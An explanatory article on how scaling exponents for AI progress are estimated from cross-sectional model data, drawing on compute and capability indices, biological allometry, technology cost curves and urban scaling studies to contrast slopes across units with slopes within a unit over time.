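# Estimating scaling exponents for AI progress from cross-sectional model data

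## Training compute, capability scores and the kinds of data on AI models

In AI forecasting, a scaling relationship describes how a measure of a model's capability changes with an input to AI development, most often the amount of computation used to train the model. Researchers usually estimate it by collecting data on many models, plotting one quantity against the other and fitting a straight line. Forecasters then use the line's slope to predict how fast AI will progress, and sometimes whether progress will speed up. Whether the data support such forecasts depends on whether they vary across models, dates or both.

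Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains much of the public data on AI models. One of its charts, *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), is a typical starting point for forecasts. It plots language models' accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, against the estimated computation used to train them. Above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, accuracy rises by around 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in computation. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024, which is 0.6 to 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who assumes this growth will continue would therefore predict a gain of 7 or 8 points over the next year. But the 12-point figure comes from comparing models with one another, and the chart doesn't follow any developer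 from one year to the next.

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combines Epoch's training compute figures with measurements by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, of the task length (in human working time) at which each model succeeds half the time. Across the plotted models, ten times the compute was associated with about five times the task length. The post extrapolates this trend to tasks that would take a person 100 years and estimates that they would require about 10³⁵ operations, far more than the roughly 10³¹ that 500,000 Nvidia GB300 units could deliver in a year. A commenter plotted only OpenAI's models, using guesses from OpenAI's o3 for their training compute. On that plot, month-long tasks required three and a half orders of magnitude more compute than o3, and the commenter projected that models would reach them in early 2029 if compute grew tenfold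 each year.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. Totals run past twenty digits, so people compare them by factors of ten. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as covering the final version of a system, which leaves out the experiments that came before. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Training compute is therefore a poor proxy for the size of a laboratory's research effort.

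Developers often keep the total to themselves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, describes two main ways to work it out. The preferred one counts operations. For a transformer, the standard design of language models, the rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. (If the developer runs through the data more than once, the number of passes multiplies the result.) The network needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and the step that adjusts the parameters costs twice as much again, which makes six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second method multiplies chip-time by the peak speed of the chip and by the share of that peak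 a real training run achieves, typically 30 to 50%.

The two methods can disagree. For Llama 3 70B, the table behind Denain's chart shows 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by counting operations and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from the hardware, and Epoch AI entered the geometric mean, 7.9 × 10²⁴. That difference is barely visible on a logarithmic axis, but others are larger. Epoch AI's 90% intervals allow a factor of 3 either way for entries it labels confident, 10 for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones, such as GPT-4. Some entries are estimated from benchmark scores, based on the compute used by models with similar results. Epoch AI warns users to drop these before studying how scores depend on compute, because the compute figures were themselves derived from scores.

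Many models have no compute estimate, and the gaps are not random. Denain notes that the chart leaves out many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1.

### Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Such scores have a floor and a ceiling. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP barely beat guessing, and some do worse than guessing because they mishandle the answer format. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. A benchmark saturates when several models get nearly everything right and it can no longer distinguish between them. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, so no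 single one can cover a long stretch of history.

Ho and colleagues therefore stitched 38 benchmarks together, using the fact that many of their 179 models had scores on several of them. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that draws on 41 benchmarks by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*. The core of the method is one equation:

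expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which governs how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. As ECI rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best match thousands of observed scores. It does not use release dates or training compute, so a later plot of ECI against either does not simply reproduce an assumption made in the fitting.

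The zero and unit of the index are arbitrary, because the equation predicts the same scores if every C and D is doubled and every α halved, or if 10 is added to every C and D. Ho and colleagues gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5, on its high setting, at 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. It therefore makes no sense to call GPT-5 "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Epoch AI notes that scores also shift slightly as new results come in, so an ECI figure should carry a date.

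It is harder to settle whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains. Epoch says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. That seems right, because a differently shaped curve in the equation would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. The spacing does have some outside support, since Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores line up well with the logarithm of METR's task lengths (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). However, both measures are based on test tasks and could share the same distortions.

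### Power laws, exponents and elasticities

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP is as long as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, though the second adds ten times as many operations.

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^b. For example, with the invented values a = 3 and b = 0.5, x = 100 gives y = 30 and x = 10,000 gives y = 300, so a hundredfold rise in x multiplies y by ten, whatever the starting value of x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Its slope, b, is the scaling exponent. In the task-length post, b is 0.694. Since 10^0.694 is about 5, tenfold compute corresponds to about five times the task length, which explains the post's title. With GPT models alone, b drops to 0.509, or about 3.2 times the task length per tenfold compute, but that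 fit has only four points.

Power laws suit quantities with a natural zero, such as task length or a model's error rate. ECI has no natural zero, so shifting the whole scale by 10 points would change any exponent fitted to it. Analysts therefore usually put only compute on a logarithmic axis and measure the compute slope, which is the gain in score that goes with a tenfold increase in training compute. For Llama 3.1, Epoch AI lists 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the 405-billion-parameter version, which is 4.8 times as much, or 0.68 factors of ten. Their ECI scores are 125.48 and 128.97 in Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026. Dividing the gain of 3.49 points by 0.68 gives a compute slope of about 5 points. The 90% intervals of the two scores overlap, so this example illustrates the calculation but is weak evidence for the slope's value. Denain's 12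 points per tenfold increase in compute is also a compute slope, measured in percentage points of accuracy.

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, with everything else held fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way throughout its models of AI research. If a laboratory reran the same recipe with 1% more compute and the model's task length rose by 0.5%, the elasticity would be 0.5. For an exact power function, the elasticity equals the exponent. But an exponent fitted to observed data need not be an elasticity, because other causes may vary along with compute. In the task-length plot, other things did vary. Qwen2 72B took roughly as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but manages much longer tasks, and the post's author says that the slope mixes the effects of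 compute and better algorithms.

### What varies in each kind of data

A cross-section is data on many units, such as models or laboratories, at one date or within a period short enough to treat as one date. Denain's chart is only loosely a cross-section, because its models came out between 2023 and early 2025, and the newer ones, such as DeepSeek-R1, outperform older ones with the same compute.

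A model family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, released at nearly the same time and trained with a similar recipe, so training compute varies while the methods stay much the same. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes on 23 July 2024, with ECI scores from 115.35 for the smallest to 128.97 for the largest. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) examined many such families. Within each family that had a controlled recipe, a general capability score drawn from standard benchmarks rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with R² above 0.9. However, open model families typically have only three to five sizes, which Ruan and colleagues consider too few for reliable predictions about larger models.

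With frontier records, time is what varies. The frontier record is the best score that any model has reached up to a given date, so the series moves only when a new model beats the old best. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.48 on the ECI in June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 followed in July with 161.06 and 161.59, and neither enters the series. Nor does the series track any one developer: since late 2024 the record has passed between OpenAI and Google DeepMind several times before going to Anthropic. (The word "frontier" has other uses. In its study of compute growth, Epoch AI applies it to any model that ranked in the top ten by training compute at its release.)

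A panel follows the same units over several dates, so it contains both kinds of variation. In AI the natural unit is the laboratory. The same Epoch study traced the largest models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI separately and found that their training compute grew by factors of about 5, 5 and 7 a year, respectively (the 90% interval for OpenAI is 3 to 10). Epoch AI's newer *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). A panel built from either source would be very small, with only three or five laboratories.

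### Four quantities

"The scaling trend" can refer to any of four quantities. One is the slope across units, which compares different models or laboratories, as Denain's chart does. Another is the slope within a unit, which follows one unit over time. For example, Meta's largest Llama 2 model took about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scores 113.57 on the ECI, while Llama 3.1 405B, a year later, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 128.97. Meta's score rose 15.4 points over 1.67 factors of ten, or roughly 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, which can differ from the slope across developers.

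A growth rate is measured per unit of time, unlike either slope. For training compute, it is a multiple per year. For the ECI, it is points per year, because percentage changes in it are meaningless. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024.

Acceleration is a rise over time in a growth rate. Epoch AI reports that growth in the ECI frontier accelerated from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to May 2024. When Epoch AI tested whether that rate had risen, no alternative fitted robustly better than steady exponential growth, though the data could not rule out a speed-up. Steady fourfold growth adds more operations each year than the year before, so it is acceleration on a linear scale but not on a logarithmic one. Anyone claiming acceleration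 therefore needs to specify both the quantity and the scale.

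## A power law between two growing quantities gives the ratio of their growth rates

When two quantities grow together, the slope of one against the other on logarithmic axes is the ratio of their growth rates. The slope would be the same if both grew twice as fast. Biologists worked this out a century ago while studying allometry, the way an animal's proportions change with its size. The same result explains why two rival methods of forecasting technology costs usually give almost the same answer.

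### Huxley's law of relative growth

In 1897 the Dutch naturalist Eugène Dubois compared related species of mammals and proposed that brain weight rises as a power of body weight. He put the exponent between 0.51 and 0.55, so doubling body weight multiplies brain weight by less than 1.5. A year later the French physiologist Louis Lapicque applied the same formula to dogs of different sizes and got 0.25. Both men compared adults, and Gayon notes in *History of the Concept of Allometry* that neither took an interest in how an individual animal grows.

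Albert Pézard brought growth into the subject in the 1910s, when he measured the combs and spurs of cockerels and plotted them against the size of the bird rather than its age. He found that the spurs grew roughly in proportion to the body, while the comb did not. The British biologist Julian Huxley supplied a formula in 1924. He plotted the weight of the fiddler crab's large claw against the weight of the rest of the crab on logarithmic axes, and the points fell almost on a straight line, as Stevens recounts in *Darwin and Huxley revisited*. Huxley gathered many more examples in *Problems of relative growth* (1932). One was a species of ant in which head length rises as the 2.06th power of abdomen length, so an ant with an abdomen twice as long has a head about four times as long.

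The law has the form y = a·x^b, where x is the size of the body and y is the size of the part. In Gayon's account, Huxley's insight was that the exponent b is the ratio of their growth rates, not their sizes. For example, a claw with a hypothetical exponent of 1.5 would grow by about 1.5% whenever the rest of the body grew by 1%, whatever the claw's initial size.

Biologists distinguish three kinds of allometry, according to what they compare. *Variation in the ontogenetic allometry of horn length in bovids* uses the term ontogenetic allometry for measurements at different ages, static allometry for individuals of one population at a similar age, and evolutionary allometry for different populations or species. A cockerel measured repeatedly as it grows gives an ontogenetic exponent, Lapicque's dogs a static one and Dubois's mammals an evolutionary one. (The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould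 drew the line elsewhere. He counted comparisons between related species as static too, and kept "dynamic" for the growth of individuals and for change along a lineage.)

### How time drops out

Suppose that x grows at a constant rate g and y at a constant rate h, and that both start at 1. Then

x = e^(gt) and y = e^(ht).

The first equation gives t = (ln x)/g. Putting this into the second gives

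y = e^(h·(ln x)/g) = x^(h/g).

Time no longer appears, and the exponent is h/g. Other starting values would change the constant in front of x but not the exponent. The exponent is 0.5 if x doubles every year and y every two years, and also if x doubles every century and y every two centuries.

The rates needn't be constant, as long as their ratio is. Chen (2025), in *On Measure Problems in Allometric Analysis of Cities*, where the subject is urban growth, starts from the ratio itself:

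(dy / y dt) / (dx / x dt) = b.

The numerator is the growth rate of y and the denominator the growth rate of x. Since dt appears in both, it cancels and leaves dy/y = b·dx/x, whose solution is y = a·x^b. Read in the other direction, a power law means that at every moment

growth rate of y = b × growth rate of x.

The return to research is also a ratio of this kind, with research effort as x and algorithmic efficiency as y. Forecasters use it to judge whether AI progress could be self-reinforcing.

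All of this assumes that x and y are growing, but the adult mammals in Dubois's data were not. His exponent is therefore a ratio of growth rates only under a further assumption, which Han, Bai and Wang (2023) make explicit in *Exponential Cell Division and Allometric Scaling in Metabolic Ecology*. In their model, an animal's cells multiply by a factor r₁ in each generation of cells and an organ's cells by r₂, which gives an exponent of ln r₂ / ln r₁. Related species share both factors and differ in size because their cells divide more or fewer times. All the species therefore lie on one growth curve, and comparing adults gives the same exponent as following a single animal as it grows. If the factors differed between species, the two methods could give different exponents.

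### One exponent, three futures

Knowing the exponent exactly does not tell us how fast either quantity grows over time. For example, if y = x^0.5 and x = 1 at t = 0, x could grow exponentially (x = e^t), linearly (x = 1 + t), or hyperbolically (x = 1/(1 − t)), in which case it becomes infinite as t approaches 1.

| Path of x | Growth rate of y at t = 0 | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.9 | Value of y at t = 0.9 |
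|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^t | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.57 |
| 1 + t | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 1.38 |
| 1/(1 − t) | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 3.16 |

The exponent is 0.5 in every row, and the growth rates are the same at the start. But y grows steadily on the first path, more and more slowly on the second, and faster and faster without limit on the third.

All three paths give the same straight line when y is plotted against x on logarithmic axes. Each path passes through the point x = 1.9, y = 1.38, for example, but the first reaches it at t = 0.64, the second at t = 0.9 and the third at t = 0.47. Someone with a thousand perfect but undated measurements of x and y could not tell which path produced them. More undated measurements would make the estimate of the exponent more precise, but they would not help show whether growth is accelerating.

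### Moore's law and Wright's law

Technology forecasters met the same problem in their cost data. One rule they use is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which unit cost falls exponentially with time. Another is Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs, in which unit cost falls as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. People often interpret Wright's law as "learning by doing", meaning that costs fall because manufacturers gain experience.

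In 1979 D. Sahal pointed out that the two rules can be equivalent. If cost falls at a rate m while cumulative production grows at a rate g, then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −w, where w = m/g. This is Huxley's ratio, except that one of the quantities shrinks instead of growing.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both rules and four alternatives. They collected annual costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors, in series of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted each formula to the data up to a past year, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible pair of years, which gave 37,745 forecast errors.

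Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Nagy and colleagues measured each forecast's error in factors of ten, took its square root, and modelled how that grew with the length of the forecast. For the five formulas they kept, the square root started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. By that model, a typical ten-year forecast with any of the five misses by a factor of roughly 1.5. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas.

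They also checked Sahal's explanation directly. They estimated w for each technology from cost and cumulative production, estimated m and g separately from the two trends over time, and plotted w against m/g. The points clustered tightly around the line w = m/g. In almost every case, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially.

The sixth formula, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but made such large and erratic forecasting errors that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. This is probably because the logarithm of cumulative production is a straight line in time when cumulative production grows exponentially. The formula then contains nearly the same variable twice, and the data can't show how much of the fall in cost is due to time and how much to production.

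In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the check on 51 technologies with a different statistical model, which relates yearly changes in cost to yearly changes in cumulative production. Sahal's relation held again. Their estimates also show that an exponent gives little information about speed. The table below converts their logarithmic rates to percentages a year.

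| Technology | Exponent in Wright's law | Growth of cumulative production | Fall in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | −0.911 | 84% | 45% |
| Geothermal electricity | −0.910 | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Transistors | −0.849 | 79% | 39% |
| Phenol | −0.853 | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Titanium dioxide | −1.194 | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Wind turbines | −0.071 | 43% | 3.7% |

Hard disks and geothermal electricity have practically the same exponent, but at these rates the cost of hard disks halves in about 14 months and that of geothermal electricity in about 14 years. The last two rows show the reverse. Titanium dioxide and wind turbines became cheaper at almost the same rate, although one exponent is 17 times the other. (The exponent for titanium dioxide deserves some caution. Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much each industry had produced before its records began, and for slow-growing products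 this correction pushes the exponent up.)

Telling the two laws apart requires technologies whose production grew unevenly. Lafond and colleagues show that Wright's exponent can be estimated more precisely, and forecasts based on it are more accurate, when the growth of cumulative production fluctuates a lot. But cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out fluctuations in annual production. By their approximation, if production grows at 10% a year on average, the growth rate of cumulative production has only about a twentieth of the variance of the growth rate of production.

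Lafond and colleagues forecast solar panel prices with both Wright's law and Moore's law, assuming cumulative production would keep growing at its past rate, and both gave a fall of about 11% a year. Nagy and colleagues consider a sudden increase in the growth of solar panel production, in which case Wright's law predicts that costs will fall faster and Moore's law predicts no change in their rate of decline. Suppose, for illustration, that the logarithmic growth rate of cumulative production doubled. With Lafond and colleagues' exponent of −0.380, Wright's law would give a fall of about 21% a year, while Moore's law would still give 11%. Two formulas that were almost impossible to tell apart in the historical data would therefore disagree widely just when progress might be speeding up. Even under Wright's law, the acceleration would come entirely from the assumed faster growth in production,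 since the exponent stays at −0.380.

Training compute has grown about as smoothly as production did in many of these industries. AI capability should therefore fit about equally well against compute and against release date, and neither fit would be evidence against the other. This is an inference from the cost data, which include no AI models.

### Predicting one quantity from the other

An exponent does support a prediction of y for a given x. Huxley used it this way in an argument about evolution. He argued that if a power law holds throughout a group, and natural selection favours larger animals, their proportions will shift in a regular direction without any built-in plan. He was answering biologists who believed that species evolve along predetermined courses, because fossils seemed to show features such as antlers growing steadily larger in proportion to the body. The exponent predicts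 the proportions at each body size, but how long the change takes depends on how fast the animals get bigger.

A forecaster likewise needs to get the path of x from another source. Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law using the actual later production figures, which nobody has when making a real forecast, and it still only slightly outperformed Moore's law. With the exponent of 0.694 from the task-length post, four- to fivefold annual growth in compute implies that task lengths grow 2.6- to 3.1-fold a year. If compute growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year (an invented figure), the same exponent would imply only 1.3-fold growth in task lengths. For ECI scores, the compute slope takes the place of the exponent.

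The relation between x and y must also continue to hold. A straight line on logarithmic axes is limited evidence of this, because very different processes can produce one. In his 1932 review of Huxley's book, the biologist C. F. A. Pantin called the formula empirical and observed that a variety of possible relations reduce approximately to it. Random variation weakens this evidence further. *Stochastic Ontogenetic Allometry* treats the two growing traits as random processes and finds that the law is then exact only as an idealisation, because its constants can drift over time.

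Whether the relation still holds when someone deliberately changes x depends on which quantity drives the other. Lafond and colleagues regard the correlation between cost and cumulative production as well established, but not the claim that production drives costs down. Cheaper products sell better, so part of the correlation may arise because lower costs raise production. The direction of causation hardly matters for a forecast that assumes business as usual, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to subsidise production to make a technology cheaper.

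The exponent has to come from the right kind of comparison. Dubois's figures for different species predict that a dog twice as heavy as another will have a brain about 1.4 or 1.5 times as heavy, while Lapicque's exponent for dogs predicts a brain 1.2 times as heavy.

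## Slopes across units and slopes within a unit

A slope fitted across units at one date matches the slope along a unit's own history only if larger units don't start from systematically higher or lower levels of the outcome, and nothing but size changes the outcome over time. Cities provide the best evidence of how often these conditions fail, because their statistics cover hundreds of cities over several decades.

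Researchers who study urban scaling usually plot a city total, such as income or road length, against population on logarithmic axes for many cities in one year. An exponent above 1 means that larger cities have more of the quantity per inhabitant, and an exponent below 1 means they have less. Because the exponent compares different cities in the same year, it does not necessarily predict how the quantity will change in one city as it grows.

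### What a snapshot estimates

Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, starts from a power law in which each unit has its own constant. In logarithms, and leaving out random deviations, it is

y_i = c_i + β·x_i.

The subscript i labels the unit, x_i is the logarithm of its size, and y_i is the logarithm of its output. The scaling exponent is β, called b in the previous section. The intercept c_i covers whatever makes one city richer or poorer than another of the same size, such as a good harbour or a well-educated workforce.

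A line fitted across the units at one date estimates

β + Cov(c, x)/Var(x).

The covariance, Cov(c, x), is positive if larger units tend to have higher intercepts and negative if they tend to have lower ones. The variance, Var(x), measures how spread out the sizes are. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope we would get by regressing the intercepts on size, if we could see the intercepts. Kirkley cites econometric work from 1978 and 1982 for the formula.

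A small invented example shows why the snapshot can't reveal the intercepts. A city of 100,000 people has a total income of $1 billion, and a city of 1 million has $12.6 billion. In base-10 logarithms, x is 5 and 6, and y is 9.0 and 10.1. Three people who believe in three different exponents can all fit these data perfectly:

| Assumed β | Intercept of small city | Intercept of large city | Slope of intercepts against size | Sum of β and that slope |
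|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

In general, if we raise β by δ and lower each intercept by δ·x_i, every y stays the same. Adding more cities doesn't help, because each one adds one data point and one unknown intercept, so the snapshot still determines only the sum, 1.1.

A second observation of the same city is more useful. If the small city grows to 200,000 people and its intercept stays the same, its income should be $2.0 billion with a β of 1.0 and $2.3 billion with a β of 1.2. No single intercept can offset a change in the exponent at both sizes. Kirkley uses this fact to derive a limit on how finely any set of histories can distinguish exponents.

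Giving every unit a free intercept is arguably too cautious, and Kirkley calls the choice conservative. A researcher can estimate β directly from the snapshot if they have reasons from outside it to think that intercepts are unrelated to size.

### Income and roads in American cities

Kirkley estimated both slopes for 381 US metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019, with boundaries held fixed. To estimate the slope within cities, Kirkley subtracted each city's average and included year effects, which are separate constants for each year that remove changes shared by all cities. The resulting slope shows whether cities that gained more people than others also gained more income.

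For personal income, the exponent is 1.071 across cities and 1.013 within them. In the snapshot, a city with twice the population has about 5% more income per person. A city that doubles its own population gains about 1% per person, and the estimate is compatible with no gain at all. Kirkley found a gap in the same direction for every quantity examined:

| Quantity | Exponent across cities | Exponent within cities |
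|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 1.071 ± 0.018 | 1.013 ± 0.040 |
| GDP (2001–2019) | 1.10 ± 0.02 | 0.94 ± 0.13 |
| Government employment | 0.965 ± 0.030 | 0.708 ± 0.054 |
| Farm employment | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.39 ± 0.12 |
| Road length (743 areas, 1900–2015) | 0.84 ± 0.15 | 0.41 ± 0.06 |

A gap of 0.06 for income matters because rival theories of cities predict exponents that differ by only 0.05 to 0.1, so a bias of this size could make the wrong theory look right. Kirkley notes that we would expect this gap if productive workers and businesses move to large cities. A large city would then be richer partly because of who lives there, and a small city couldn't reproduce the effect just by adding average residents.

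For roads, the within-city exponent is 0.41 over the whole period but only 0.06 over the last fifteen years, which makes sense because road networks change slowly. A slope within a unit therefore depends on how long the unit has had to respond. Even with more than a century of data, the within-city exponent for roads is only about half the cross-sectional one. The road data therefore only partly support the argument that comparing cities captures the full long-run response because cities have had generations to adjust to their size.

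A within-city slope isn't automatically a causal effect either. Kirkley assumes in the model that unusually high or low output doesn't affect a city's size. If high incomes attract migrants, some cities grow because they are rich, and the fitted slope will wrongly include this as an effect of population on income.

### When units are scaled copies of one another

Cities may also differ in how strongly they respond to growth. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, therefore give each city its own exponent β_i as well as its own intercept. The slope across cities is then

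⟨β⟩ + Cov(x, c)/Var(x) + Cov(x, (β − ⟨β⟩)·x)/Var(x),

where ⟨β⟩ is the average of the cities' own exponents. The derivation takes three steps. The least-squares slope across cities is Cov(x, y)/Var(x). Replacing each y_i with c_i + β_i·x_i splits the covariance into a part from the intercepts and a part from the exponents. Writing each exponent as the average plus a deviation then gives the formula. The intercept part is Kirkley's bias. The part with the deviations is new, and it is positive when, roughly speaking, larger cities have steeper slopes of their own. It vanishes if all cities share one exponent.

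The two covariance parts are hard to interpret separately. A city's intercept is the value of its line extended back to a population of one, so a small change in slope changes the intercept a lot. For a city of a million people, raising the exponent from 1 to 1.5 while keeping the line on the same data point lowers the intercept by 6.9 in natural logarithms. This helps explain why Marquis and Barthelemy find large contributions that partly cancel. The formula is an identity apart from errors in fitting each city's line, so the good match they report with the measured slopes would occur for almost any data.

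Their most convincing example is the built-up area of 19 cities. Across these cities, area scales as population to the power of about 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the year. If the same relation held over time, a city that doubled its population would use only 41 to 62% more land. Within individual cities, however, area has grown roughly in proportion to population. Power laws fitted to single cities have an average exponent of 1.06, with a range of 0.5 to 1.8, but Marquis and Barthelemy find that straight lines, sometimes with one bend, generally describe the histories better.

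They use a simple model to show how this can happen. Each city's area grows linearly with its population, but once the city passes its own threshold, each additional resident takes up less land. At any date, large cities are more likely than small ones to have passed their thresholds. Large cities therefore look compact for their size, and the exponent across cities falls below 1 even though each city's area grows linearly on either side of its threshold. If additional residents instead took up more land after the threshold, the exponent would rise above 1.

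According to Marquis and Barthelemy, the French geographer Denise Pumain argues that a forecaster who uses a snapshot in this way assumes the system of cities is ergodic, meaning that one city followed through time traces the same pattern as many cities observed at one date. For this to hold, cities must be approximately scaled copies of one another with comparable histories. Under ergodicity, Chicago in 1890, with about a million inhabitants and no cars, should have resembled a city of a million today.

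Marquis and Barthelemy consider the assumption reasonable for Kleiber's law, under which an animal's metabolic rate rises as the 3/4 power of its body mass. They argue that the exponent has a clear meaning in this case because organisms of all sizes face similar constraints, particularly in transporting energy and resources through the body.

The example is weaker than it looks, because mammal orders may share an exponent but do not share a constant. Kirkley analysed 442 mammal species from five orders, including rodents, bats and primates. The slope within orders was 0.697, which lies between the traditional 3/4 and the 2/3 that some biologists defend. The orders had clearly different intercepts, so animals of the same mass but from different orders tend to burn energy at different rates. The evidence that their exponents also differ disappears once the error estimates allow for the similarity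 of species in the same family.

All these slopes also come from comparing different species, not from following individual animals as they grow. In Marshall (2020), *'Rosetta stone' for urban scaling makes sense of how cities change*, Vicky Chuqiao Yang, who studies scaling at the Santa Fe Institute, points out that cities can grow indefinitely, whereas organisms stop at maturity. Kleiber's law can estimate the metabolic rate of an unstudied species from its mass. Using it to predict how one animal's metabolism changes with growth would require separate evidence, because an exponent measured across species may not hold even within a species. For the brain weights in the previous section, the exponent across species was about twice the exponent across dogs.

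### When everything rises together

The gap between the exponents across cities and within cities seems even larger for wages than for built area, and it runs in the same direction. Marquis and Barthelemy used data on 363 US metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. Across the areas, total wages rose as the 1.13th power of population in 2006. Bettencourt (2013), the source of their data, reports an almost identical exponent of 1.126 for gross metropolitan product that year. But the average exponent within cities was between 4 and 5. Taken literally, this means that a city's total wages would rise by 4 to 5% if its population grew by 1%.

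Kirkley's 1.013 for income comes from broadly similar cities and years, and differs from Marquis and Barthelemy's estimate mainly because the two analyses treat time differently. Marquis and Barthelemy fitted each city's line over five-year windows, with one intercept per window, so their slopes include the effect of anything that raised wages in all cities during those years, such as better technology. Kirkley removes these shared changes by including year effects.

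The size of the distortion follows from the growth-rate ratio in the previous section. Suppose that wages at a given population rise everywhere at a rate η, while a city's population grows at a rate γ. Its total wages grow at η + β·γ. Dividing by the growth rate of population gives

slope over time = β + η/γ.

With β = 1.13 and population growth of 1% a year, a common trend of 3.4% a year produces a slope of about 4.5 within a city. These growth rates are illustrative but not extreme. The trend doesn't affect the slope across cities at a single point in time, because it raises wages in every city by the same proportion. Consistent with this, the average slope within cities came close to the slope across them only in the period just after the 2008 financial crisis, when a common upward trend in wages would have been weakest.

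In *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time*, Bettencourt, Yang and colleagues (2020) object to temporal exponents because of this problem. They argue that both kinds of slope mix the effects of size and time, but that the slope over time becomes unstable when population hardly changes. With β = 1.13 and an invented common trend of 2% a year, the slope is 3.13 for a city growing by 1% a year, 21.13 for one growing by 0.1%, and −2.87 for one shrinking by 0.5%. None of these slopes measures the effect of size, which is 1.13 in all three cities. They therefore prefer cross-sections, which avoid this instability and are closer to the predictions of urban theory.

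Marquis and Barthelemy reply that temporal slopes are unstable because the intercept is held fixed over time. If land use per resident is allowed to change, they say, a city's area can still grow in proportion to its population at every stage. This is a good answer for built area but not for their wage figure, because there they held the intercept fixed within each five-year window. Cross-sectional slopes can also be biased, since fixed differences between cities distort comparisons between them, just as trends distort comparisons of a city with its own past. An analysis like Kirkley's, with one constant for each city and another for each year, deals with both problems if the differences between cities stay constant over time and all cities share the same trend.

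Swedish wage data show how much of a slope over time can come from the trend. Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, followed 73 labour markets from 1990 to 2012. He included only Swedish-born men to avoid some large social changes, such as rising female employment. His exponents are for average wages, so the table adds 1 to each to make them comparable with the exponents above, which are for totals.

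| Comparison | Exponent for total wages |
|---|---|
| Across labour markets, 1990 | 1.027 |
| Across labour markets, 2012 | 1.039 |
| Within labour markets, no adjustment | 1.819 |
| Within, adjusted for GDP per person and education | 1.191 |
| Within, also following each worker's career | 1.094 |

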